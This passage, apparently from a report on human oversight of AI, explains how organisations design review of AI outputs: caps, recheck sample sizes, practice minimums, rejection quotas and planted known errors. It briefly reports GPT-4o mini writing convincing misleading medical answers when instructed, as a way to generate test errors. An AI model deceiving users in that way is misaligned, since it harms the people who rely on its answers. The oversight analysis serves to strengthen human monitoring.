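A maximum easily turns into a quota. The Indianapolis screeners set quotas for themselves even though the researchers had imposed none, and Moriarty told Paxton that American laboratories risked treating the federal limit as "something to shoot for". Moriarty had also heard rumours of managers telling staff to finish 200 slides before going home. An organisation can discourage this by leaving volume out of pay and appraisals, and by publishing accuracy next to any figure for speed.

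Caps also create backlogs. If an AI system produces 120 drafts a day and two reviewers may each approve 50, the queue grows by 20 drafts a day. After 20 working days it holds 400, or four days' work for both reviewers. Managers will then be tempted to suspend the cap, and reviewing will be most hurried when the backlog is largest. The organisation should decide in advance whether to deal with a backlog by adding a third reviewer, sending fewer drafts for review, or slowing down the AI system.

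It is harder to notice when minimum review times fail. A reviewer who must wait four minutes before approving a brief can read it in one and answer email for the other three, and the log will still record four minutes of review. A record of which source documents the reviewer opened is better evidence, though people can also learn to open documents without reading them. A fixed minimum also wastes time on easy cases, which gives reviewers a good reason to resent it.

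Extra time does little to help reviewers who expect trouble if they disagree with the machine. In 2014 Poland's labour offices began using a computer program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could receive. The program applied a fixed scoring formula to personal data and questionnaire answers, and a clerk could change the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in 2015 that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases.

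The low rate of changes does not by itself prove that the clerks missed anything, because nobody knew how often the profiles were wrong. But if the program had been wrong about 5% of people, the clerks could have corrected at most 12% of its mistakes, even if every change they made was right. Maciej Kuziemski and Gianluca Misuraca (2020) attributed the low rate to the clerks' lack of time, their fear of repercussions from supervisors, and their belief that the process was objective. A smaller caseload would have addressed only the lack of time. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished it the next year.

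The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists common false assumptions about oversight, including the belief that human operators have the authority to decide. Managers can take that authority away without formally banning disagreement, for instance by asking for a written reason only when a clerk disagrees with the program. Disagreeing then takes ten minutes and a conversation with a supervisor, while agreeing takes one click. Also asking for reasons in a random share of agreements would make the effort more equal and give supervisors some evidence of whether anybody had read the file.

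## Required amounts of review and practice

A cap gives reviewers time to check but does not ensure that they use that time. A review minimum requires them to do the reviewing. Organisations set three kinds of minimum, which people often confuse.

| Minimum | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Rechecks | A second person fully checks 10% of approved briefs | Estimate how many errors escape |
| Practice | Each analyst writes two briefs a month without AI | Keep the skill that reviewing needs |
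| Findings | Each reviewer rejects at least 5% of briefs | Show that reviewers are looking |

Rechecks and practice can both be worthwhile. Requiring a set number of rejections usually does more harm than good, because nobody knows in advance how many errors there are.

### How many rechecks are enough

Suppose that a share p of approved items contains an error. The chance that k randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)^k. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that k clean rechecks leave plausible, at 95% confidence:

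p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" when they had never seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. The rule works for samples of more than 30. For the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's example, it gives about 353 clean items and the exact formula gives 352.

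Many rules set a percentage to recheck, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number. With a 10% requirement, a month without a single error means very different things to different teams:

| Approvals a month | Rechecks | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 39% |
| 600 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 3,520 | 352 | 0.85% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.30% |

The smallest team learns almost nothing in a month. It can combine results from several months only if neither the AI system nor the work has changed, so it has to start collecting results again with each new version of the system.

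If the sample contains one error, supporting the same 0.85% claim takes about 560 items instead of 352. A good system can also fail the test, since with a true error rate of 0.5%, all 352 items will be sound only 17% of the time. A failed test is therefore a reason to draw a larger sample, not proof that the rate is too high. The organisation should fix the size of that sample beforehand, because sampling until the result looks good would let too many bad systems pass.

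The formula assumes that the second checker misses nothing. If that person catches only 80% of errors, supporting the claim takes about 440 clean items. The result also applies only to approved items. In the first section's table of 1,000 outputs, the AI was wrong 5% of the time, but only 1.1% of the approved outputs contained an error. To measure the AI's own error rate, an organisation must sample outputs before review or include rejected outputs in the sample.

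### Random and risk-weighted selection

Suppose reviewers have approved 1,000 outputs, 20 of which contain an error. A scoring program rates 200 of the outputs as high-risk, including 14 of the 20 with errors. A second checker who misses nothing has time to recheck 100.

| Items rechecked | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|
| 100 at random from all 1,000 | 2 |
| 100 at random from the high-risk group | 7 |
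| 60 from the high-risk group, 40 from the rest | 4.5 |

Checking only the 200 high-risk outputs out of 1,000 corrects the most errors but gives no information about the error rate in the other 800. A manager who applied the 7% error rate from the high-risk outputs to all 1,000 would expect 70 errors instead of 20.

The mixed sample finds more errors than a purely random one and still allows an estimate of the total number of errors. Each high-risk error found counts as 200/60, or about 3.3, errors, and each low-risk error counts as 800/40, or 20. Averaged over many samples, the estimate equals the correct total of 20 errors. A single sample gives only a rough estimate, since finding one low-risk error instead of none raises it by 20. The 10% rescreen of normal cervical smears similarly mixes random and higher-risk cases.

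Software should select which approvals to recheck after the reviewer has made them. A reviewer who knows that every tenth approval is rechecked can review that item and skip the other nine.

### Hiding the first decision from the second checker

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data from the English trial of mammogram reading order, covering 1.1 million women at 43 centres. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second reader was more likely to agree if they could see that decision. Hiding the first decision lowered the odds of recall by about 8%, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. When the two readers agree, the case is closed, so the third reader, who settles disagreements, never sees it.

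The evidence on blinding is mixed. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier work in which blinded readers recalled more women and found more cancers. Different ways of settling disagreements between readers may explain some of the conflict. A second reader who works blind can find errors. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covered 99,013 mammograms, the first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not.

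Hospital staff can complete required double-checks without checking independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on medication checks, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

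*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that a rule requiring two signatures had produced checks that were "performative at best". Nurses were short of time, and one saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts.

A second checker should work out and record their own answer from the source material instead of signing off on the first reviewer's. Their queue should include some items that the first reviewer rejected as well as approved ones, as in blind verification of fingerprints.

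### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Rechecking past reviews measures their quality but does little to keep reviewers able to find errors. To maintain that ability, reviewers may need to do some of the underlying work without AI. Two American safety rules require a minimum amount of recent practice.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* requires nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter. According to the eCFR's definitions, a shift counts only if the operator works in a crew position that requires a licence, so just being in the control room is not enough. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming.

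The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly. Those made in an advanced simulator count. Pilots who miss the minimum must make three more while observed by a check pilot, who must certify that they are proficient. These must include a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument landing in the poorest conditions the airline may fly in. The test for returning pilots is harder than the routine practice they missed, and it covers emergencies in which their skill would matter most.

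Neither minimum guarantees practice without automation. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, report that the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had limited ability to determine how often pilots did so. The type of practice matters too. In simulator research that Gan and Gan cite, pilots who relied on automation retained their skill at controlling the aircraft better than the mental skills that manual flight requires.

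For the analyst in the earlier example, a practice minimum could be writing one brief without AI every two weeks. Lijo puts the manual task at 90 minutes, so this would take about 39 hours a year. Judge-first review can provide the same practice if the analyst does the work before seeing the AI's figures.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Studies of colonoscopy provide the most direct evidence on whether people get worse at unaided work after using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

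*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

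The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), with a 95% interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not eliminate the decline. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

The study cannot establish that AI caused the fall, because other things changed between the two periods it compared. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of patients, including those examined with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found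 adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations. This was lower than the original unaided rate, though the difference was not significant after adjustment.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

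| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall to roughly 23%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. The inexperienced doctors had up to two years of ordinary learning between those periods, which could have hidden a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, that found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a single centre. The study team included developers of the AI system.

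The conflict may arise because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is gone, which would make it a change in attention or habit rather than a lasting loss of skill.

The Polish doctors performed 47% of their later examinations without AI, which is more unaided practice than most organisations would require. If AI did cause their decline, that practice alone was not enough to prevent it, and the doctors may also have needed feedback on what they missed.

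The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends monitoring detection rates before, during and after introducing AI, but does not set a minimum number of unaided cases. Its position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), adds that a period without AI may be needed to see the effect on doctors' own ability. Because the evidence is so divided, measuring unaided performance is a better first step than guessing how many unaided cases to require.

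### A better checker and a weaker fallback

In Gan and Gan's model, reviewers work with an automated checker that occasionally fails, leaving them to find errors alone. Practice and training maintain their skill but cost money, so an organisation might let that skill decline even if it cares about every error.

The model uses signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Let z(x) be the point on a standard normal curve with a share x of the curve below it. A reviewer's sensitivity, d′, is

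d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate).

Independent sources of evidence add up in squares:

d′² = B + K + G,

where B is the evidence available to people without special training, K is the reviewers' skill and G is the checker's contribution. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the detection rate is the share of the normal curve below d′ − 1.645.

Gan and Gan set B at 0.25 and calculated how much skill an organisation would maintain with each of three checkers. They assumed that the organisation pays the full cost of escaped errors and minimises its total expected cost.

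| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's contribution, G | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Reviewers' skill, K | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Detection while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Detection when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Detection ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, d′ is the square root of 16.73, or 4.09, which gives a detection rate of 99.3%. When the checker fails, d′ drops to the square root of 0.73, or 0.85, and detection drops to 21.5%. The better the checker, the less an extra unit of human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on skill. It starts rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails, so the gap is small ten periods later.

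In the long run, the best checker misses fewer errors than the weakest (8.8% against 15.0%), but during failures it leaves more undetected (41.3% against 23.0%). The long-run average is a poor guide to whether this is acceptable if the fault that disables the checker also introduces errors, or if an attacker can wait for a time when reviewers miss the most errors.

Requiring a minimum amount of practice can limit this risk. In the model, keeping reviewers skilled enough to detect at least half of the errors during any failure adds about 15% to the organisation's cost with the best checker, and nothing with the other two. Promising to retrain reviewers after a failure is not an equivalent safeguard, because their skill keeps declining until the training helps. If skill declines by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to help, reviewers must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times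 the skill they need. Accepting more false alarms helps immediately. With the best checker, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% during a failure increases initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6%.

Gan and Gan chose these numbers for illustration, not from data on real reviewers. They also assume that somebody notices when the checker fails, and that skill and automation can substitute for each other. But when an organisation tolerates very few false alarms and its checker is weak, improving the checker can make skill more valuable. The model therefore supports regularly testing reviewers unaided, but an organisation cannot take its minimum amount of practice from the table.

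### A 5% quota when 1% of outputs are wrong

A rejection quota requires reviewers to produce a set number of findings. A manager who suspects that reviewers approve everything unread might order each one to reject at least 5% of outputs. This may look reasonable if the AI system's error rate is 5%. The table shows what happens over 1,000 outputs as that rate changes, assuming the reviewer can recognise every error but does just enough to meet the quota.

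| AI error rate | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Suppose a reviewer must reject 50 of every 1,000 outputs. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who finds all 10 errors must also reject 40 sound outputs, so 80% of the rejections are mistakes. In general, when the error rate q is below the required rejection rate r, at least 1 − q/r of the rejections are false alarms. A careless reviewer can meet the same quota by rejecting 50 outputs at random, which would catch half an error on average. If the error rate rises to 10%, a reviewer can meet the quota with half of the errors still in the queue and has no further incentive to look for them.

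This is an example of Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Similarly, rejections indicate careful checking only while reviewers have no incentive to reject for the sake of rejecting.

### Evidence from inspection and moderation

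There is little direct evidence on rejection quotas, but examples from several occupations show how people respond to similar pressure. The US Patent and Trademark Office approved about 70% of applications in 2000 and fewer than half in 2008. During those years it gave some approvals an extra review, which made rejecting an application the safer choice for an examiner. In 2009 its new director, David Kappos, told examiners that patent quality did not equal rejection. The office had no formal rejection quota. Weaker applications and a 2007 Supreme Court decision probably explain part of the fall in approvals.

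Britain's Department for Work and Pensions set a target in the opposite direction, an internal measure that called for staff to uphold 80% of the disputed benefit decisions they reconsidered. Staff upheld 87.5% in 2016–17. The department dropped the target after it became public. The figures do not show that the target changed any decision, but a claimant could reasonably doubt that a reviewer with such a target had an open mind.

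Content moderation companies have set targets for how often moderators agree with auditors, instead of quotas for removing posts. In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton reported that a Facebook contractor in Phoenix rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions and aimed for 95% accuracy. Such a target gives moderators no reason to remove harmless posts, but it rewards them for predicting the auditor's opinion. Some moderators also lobbied auditors to change their scores.

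The best argument for requiring findings comes from colonoscopy. Professional societies set minimum adenoma detection rates. A doctor's rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. In 2014 Douglas Corley and colleagues found that each additional percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk. Doctors cannot easily inflate the rate by removing harmless growths, because a laboratory examines the tissue. However, the rate gives a doctor no credit for finding a second adenoma in the same patient.

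An AI review team rarely has these advantages. The share of adults with adenomas changes slowly, but a software update can change an AI system's error rate overnight. The team would also need someone to confirm every rejection, as the laboratory does for adenomas.

### Using a low override rate as a warning

An organisation can use override rates more safely by looking into why a reviewer overrides the AI unusually rarely. Similarly, in American mammography, an expert panel led by Patricia Carney proposed in 2010 that radiologists be considered for extra training if they recalled fewer than 5% or more than 12% of the women they screened. An inquiry does not require the reviewer to make any particular decision, and it may show that the AI system is excellent.

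The threshold should depend on the AI's current error rate, which random rechecks can estimate. If the error rate is q and a competent reviewer detects a share d of errors, a run of n outputs without a rejection becomes surprising at about

n = 3/(q·d).

The rule of three also gives the number of outputs in a row without a rejection that should raise doubts about a reviewer's attention. If 2% of outputs contain errors and an attentive reviewer catches 80% of them, that number is about 190. If only 0.5% contain errors, it rises to 750, and a run of 200 would be unremarkable. The formula ignores false alarms, which would make such runs rarer, so it errs in the reviewer's favour.

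About one in 20 competent reviewers will still cross the threshold by chance in each run of that length. Investigators should therefore start with evidence that is easy to collect, such as how long the reviewer spent and which source documents they opened. They should also ask whether the reviewer felt free to disagree. In the Polish labour offices, these questions could have revealed that the clerks lacked time and feared their supervisors.

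The warning can become a quota for rejections if reviewers learn the threshold and expect trouble for crossing it. A reviewer could avoid an inquiry by rejecting one sound output in every hundred. Checking a sample of rejections would discourage this, and so would keeping an inquiry off the reviewer's record when the approvals turn out to be sound.

Checking that a reviewer's approvals are sound takes a lot of time. If a reviewer has approved everything unread and 2% of the outputs are wrong, a second checker needs to recheck about 150 outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At ten minutes each, that is 25 hours to check one reviewer.

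## Planting known errors in the review stream

Planting known errors in a reviewer's ordinary work tests the reviewer much faster than rechecking approvals does, because the organisation already knows where the errors are. Someone who catches 80% of errors would miss three planted ones in a row less than 1% of the time, so three straight misses justify a closer look.

Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea of planting known errors to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports have used the technique for decades. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose it for people who work with AI advice, and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

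### From a sound draft to a planted error

Planting an error starts with changing one fact in an output that someone has fully checked. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes this method for testing AI systems on chemistry problems. If the tone or length also changes, nobody can tell what gave the error away. The rule is easy to break, and three of the five altered cases in Lavinda's pilot changed more than one thing. The unaltered copy can be used to detect false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects it has rejected a correct output.

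Planted errors should cover the kinds of mistake the AI system makes, at several levels of severity. For the financial brief in the earlier example, the plan might include these:

| Kind of error | Subtle version | Blatant version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong period | Net income for the year to date instead of the quarter | Net income from five years ago |
| Wrong calculation | Operating margin of 12.4% instead of 12.1% | Operating margin of 121% |
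| Omission | No mention that a company has restated its revenue | One of the three companies is missing |

The mix of blatant and subtle errors planted affects the measured detection rate. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted 357 errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and almost every AI reviewer they tested caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. An organisation that plants mainly blatant errors will get a rate that overstates how well its reviewers catch subtle ones, so it should calculate a separate rate for each level of severity.

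An AI system can write the errors in bulk. When Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to mislead its users convincingly, it attributed a heart sound to the wrong condition. It usually gave the right answer without that instruction. A person still has to confirm that each planted error is an error, or the organisation may mark a reviewer down for approving a correct output.

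Software then inserts the altered outputs into the queue at random, at a set rate and in the same format as everything else. Each one has a hidden tag, and the release system blocks any tagged item, even if the reviewer approved it. The reviewer then learns that the item was a test and sees where the error was. The log records the kind of error, its severity, the time the reviewer took and the result. Reviewers may remember the answers or tell colleagues, so the organisation has to retire used items and keep writing new ones.

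In some jobs even a brief deception is dangerous. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a hospital manager could time the tests to avoid emergencies, and that doctors could be allowed to suspend them. For nuclear command and control, they rule out live tests and recommend a separate training environment.

### Measuring attention and raising it

An organisation can plant errors to measure a reviewer's detection rate, and also to keep the reviewer alert by making errors less rare. To measure the rate, it needs enough planted errors for a reliable estimate, and it wants reviewers to behave as they would without them. Alertness depends on what reviewers expect, so to improve it the organisation has to tell them about the programme or plant errors often enough for them to notice.

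To estimate a detection rate d to within a margin m, at 95% confidence, the number of planted errors required is about

1.96² · d(1 − d) / m².

For a detection rate of 80% and a margin of 10 points, that is 62 planted errors. Halving the margin to 5 points takes 246. A reviewer who handles 50 outputs a day would need this long to meet 62 of them:

| Share of outputs with a planted error | Outputs reviewed | Working days |
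|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 62,000 | 1,240 |
| 1% | 6,200 | 124 |
| 3% | 2,067 | 41 |
| 10% | 620 | 12 |

Hunter and colleagues give the example of doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients, where one email in a thousand contains an error. At that rate, it would take about five years to measure how often one doctor who sends 50 emails a day catches errors, though a hospital with hundreds of doctors could estimate its overall catch rate within weeks. Small teams can usually measure only their combined catch rate, because an analyst who approves one brief a day would need two and a half years even if 10% of the briefs contained errors.

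A detection rate can also mislead on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. Gan and Gan therefore recommend scoring sound cases as well. In their example, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′, the sensitivity index from the previous section, with a standard error of about 0.25. Using 400 sound cases reduces the standard error to 0.16. When false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, which are also much easier to prepare.

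### Estimating how many errors escaped

Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors reviewers missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They tag some, release them, and see what share of a later catch has tags. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, applied this reasoning to programming errors in the early 1970s.

Suppose the organisation plants S errors and reviewers catch s of them, along with n natural errors. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, reviewers have caught a share s/S of both. The total number of natural errors is then about

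n · S / s.

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, along with 12 natural ones, the estimated total of natural errors is 12 × 50/40 = 15, so they missed an estimated three.

This estimate is rough. With 40 of 50 planted errors caught, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, so reviewers may have missed as few as one or two natural errors or as many as six. Chance variation in how many natural errors they caught widens the range further.

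A larger problem is that this method assumes natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers who catch 80% of planted errors also catch 80% of natural ones, the 12 natural errors they caught imply that three escaped. If they catch only 40% of natural errors, 18 escaped. A full recheck of 300 outputs, chosen at random from 1,000 approved ones, should find about one error if three escaped and about five if 18 did. An organisation that finds five should make its planted errors harder to find.

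### What planting does to checking time

In Lijo's model, the earlier reviewer who bears only 60 of the 600 minutes that a missed error costs has a threshold q† of 10%, and so does no checking at a natural error rate of 5%. If the organisation plants errors in a further 10% of items, the share of faulty items rises to 15%, and the best checking time becomes

5 · ln(15/10) ≈ 2 minutes.

The reviewer finds a third of the errors in two minutes, so the number of uncaught natural errors falls from 50 to 33 per 1,000 drafts.

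Planting 100 errors would save time overall as long as each took less than about 78 minutes to write and check. Two minutes on each of 1,000 drafts adds up to 34 hours, while catching 17 more natural errors saves everyone concerned about 164 hours.

These illustrative figures assume that the reviewer cannot tell planted errors from natural ones and loses the same amount by missing either kind. If missing a planted error has no consequences, a reviewer who knows this has no reason to look for one, and the best checking time stays at zero.

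Two minutes is also far less than the 8.9 minutes that would suit the organisation. To reach 8.9 minutes by planting alone, the organisation would have to put errors in more than half of the items, or keep the rate at 10% and impose a penalty of about 280 minutes, for instance in retraining, for each planted error a reviewer misses. That penalty would give reviewers good reason to reject anything doubtful, and the model does not account for false alarms.

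Planting errors works much better on the over-trusting reviewer, who counts the full cost of an escaped error but believes the AI system is wrong only 0.5% of the time. If the organisation announces that it will plant errors in 2% of items, this reviewer expects 2.5% to be faulty, and the best checking time rises from zero to 5.4 minutes. The same announcement would not get the reviewer who bears only a tenth of the cost to start checking, because that reviewer would expect 7% of items to be faulty, which is still below their threshold for checking.

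### Weapons projected into luggage

Airport security has the most experience with planted errors. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners who notice a threat press a button and immediately learn whether it was projected. If it was, they inspect the bag again without the added image. Hofer and Schwaninger write in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message also appears when a screener has not reacted to a projected image within a set time.

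Airports typically project threat images onto 1% to 4% of bags. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether the scores are reliable and valid enough for these uses. Their data covered four years at one European airport, with nearly 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners.

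The researchers first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. The usual measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It should be at least 0.7 for a first impression, and at least 0.8 and preferably 0.9 for a score that affects someone's job. Reaching 0.7 took 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. The number rose because scores had bunched together near the top. On average over the four years, reaching 0.8 took 214 images and reaching 0.9 took 481. The average screener saw 345 in half a year, so the airport could seldom meet the 0.9 standard for decisions about individuals.

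The researchers then compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the X-ray position. Screeners who did better on projected images were more likely to find the real item, with nearly 50% higher odds for each standard deviation increase in projection score. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones. The projection scores were therefore useful for comparing screeners but overestimated how many real items they would find.

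Scores on projected images rose over the four years. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of the images a year. Every screener worked with projected images, so Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the projections made anyone more alert. The evidence on that question comes mainly from laboratory studies.

### Rare targets in the laboratory

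*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%. People also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They become less willing to report a target, which is different from becoming worse at seeing one.

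Planting errors might only make reviewers less reluctant to object, without making them better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of sound outputs. By objecting more readily, the same reviewer could catch 80% and wrongly reject 4%. The sensitivity index d′ is about 2.6 in both cases, so the reviewer's ability has not changed. If 50 of 1,000 outputs were faulty, the reviewer would catch five more errors and reject 19 more sound outputs. That is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least about four times as much harm as rejecting a sound output.

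In early experiments, Wolfe's team tried seven changes to a visual search task with rare targets, such as forcing slower responses or having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find the rare ones, and the bursts also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got a better result. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. In an ordinary session, each student searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another session, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. About half of the students saw these in a burst in the middle, as in Wolfe's study. For the rest, the researchers scattered them among the ordinary displays, and all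 50 contained a T.

Both methods significantly increased the share of ordinary targets that students found, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. Students also searched displays without a target for longer before giving up, an average of 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. Scattered planting worked about as well as a burst and has the advantage of letting an employer track a reviewer's performance through the day.

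Three further experiments narrowed the claim. When students looked for two different letters, planting one of them mostly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking suggested that planting drew people's attention to shapes like the planted ones without making them inspect more of the display. The last experiment suggested that planting helped because people believed targets were more common, and that feedback alone did not help. If AI review works the same way, planting wrong figures would make reviewers look harder at figures but do little to help them notice a missing paragraph.

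This experiment planted a large number of targets, scattering 50 extra ones among 250 displays, which raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. Planting at the European airport raised it from almost nothing to only 2.9%, well within the range where laboratory searchers miss many targets. An organisation that plants errors in 1% or 2% of outputs may get a good measurement without making reviewers much more alert.

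Feedback can make reviewers less alert. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people grew more reluctant to report rare targets if they learned after every item whether they had been right. Nearly all of this feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In a road-hazard task, the prevalence effect appeared only when people got feedback. In a mammogram task, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them report too many cancers. These findings favour telling reviewers which planted errors they caught or missed, without congratulating them each time they approve a sound output.

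Planting errors may also be no better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 laboratory study, found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Double reading is a demanding standard, though, and planting could still be attractive to an organisation that cannot afford a second reader.

### Hidden samples and test questions

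American clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose correct results they do not know, alongside samples from real patients. For most regulated tests, a laboratory receives five of these samples three times a year and must get at least 80% of them right. Staff know which samples these are, so the rules require them to treat the samples like any patient's and forbid them to compare results with other laboratories. Even so, a check that staff can recognise measures a laboratory's equipment and skill better than it measures how careful the staff usually are.

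Staff can perform much worse on test samples when they cannot recognise them as tests. In a study published in 1985, Hugh Hansen and colleagues had drug-treatment clinics send prepared urine samples to the 13 laboratories that served them, as if the samples came from patients. Some laboratories detected every cocaine-positive sample, and at least one missed them all. Such failures could have continued unnoticed for years, because a clinic that receives a negative result has little reason to question it.

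People who screen cervical slides in the United States also take an individual ten-slide test every year. By the formula above, ten slides estimate an 80% detection rate only to within about 25 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify someone who has lost the skill but not to rank competent screeners. The test also doesn't measure how alert screeners are in routine work, because people pay attention when they know they are being tested.

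Companies that hire people to label data for AI systems hide test questions among the ordinary ones, and remove or retrain labellers who get too many wrong. Writing the questions by hand is slow, so in 2011 David Oleson and colleagues at CrowdFlower, a data-labelling company, described a way to produce them automatically. Their software took items with known answers and introduced the kinds of error that workers often overlooked. An AI review team could do the same with a list of errors its reviewers have missed before.

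Labellers can learn to recognise test questions. Alessandro Checco, Jo Bates and Gianluca Demartini showed in 2018 how workers could pool what they had seen to identify the repeated questions. They could then answer those carefully and rush through the rest. The defence is to use each question rarely, which increases the cost.

### Planted errors in AI outputs

Researchers have often put deliberate errors into AI outputs to see whether people notice. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with an AI system that assesses videos of teaching. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct assessments. They spotted 51% of false positives, in which the AI wrongly reported something as present, and 40% of false negatives. They changed their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, and only about a sixth of those changes were in the wrong direction, so most of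 the errors they overlooked did not make their own ratings worse.

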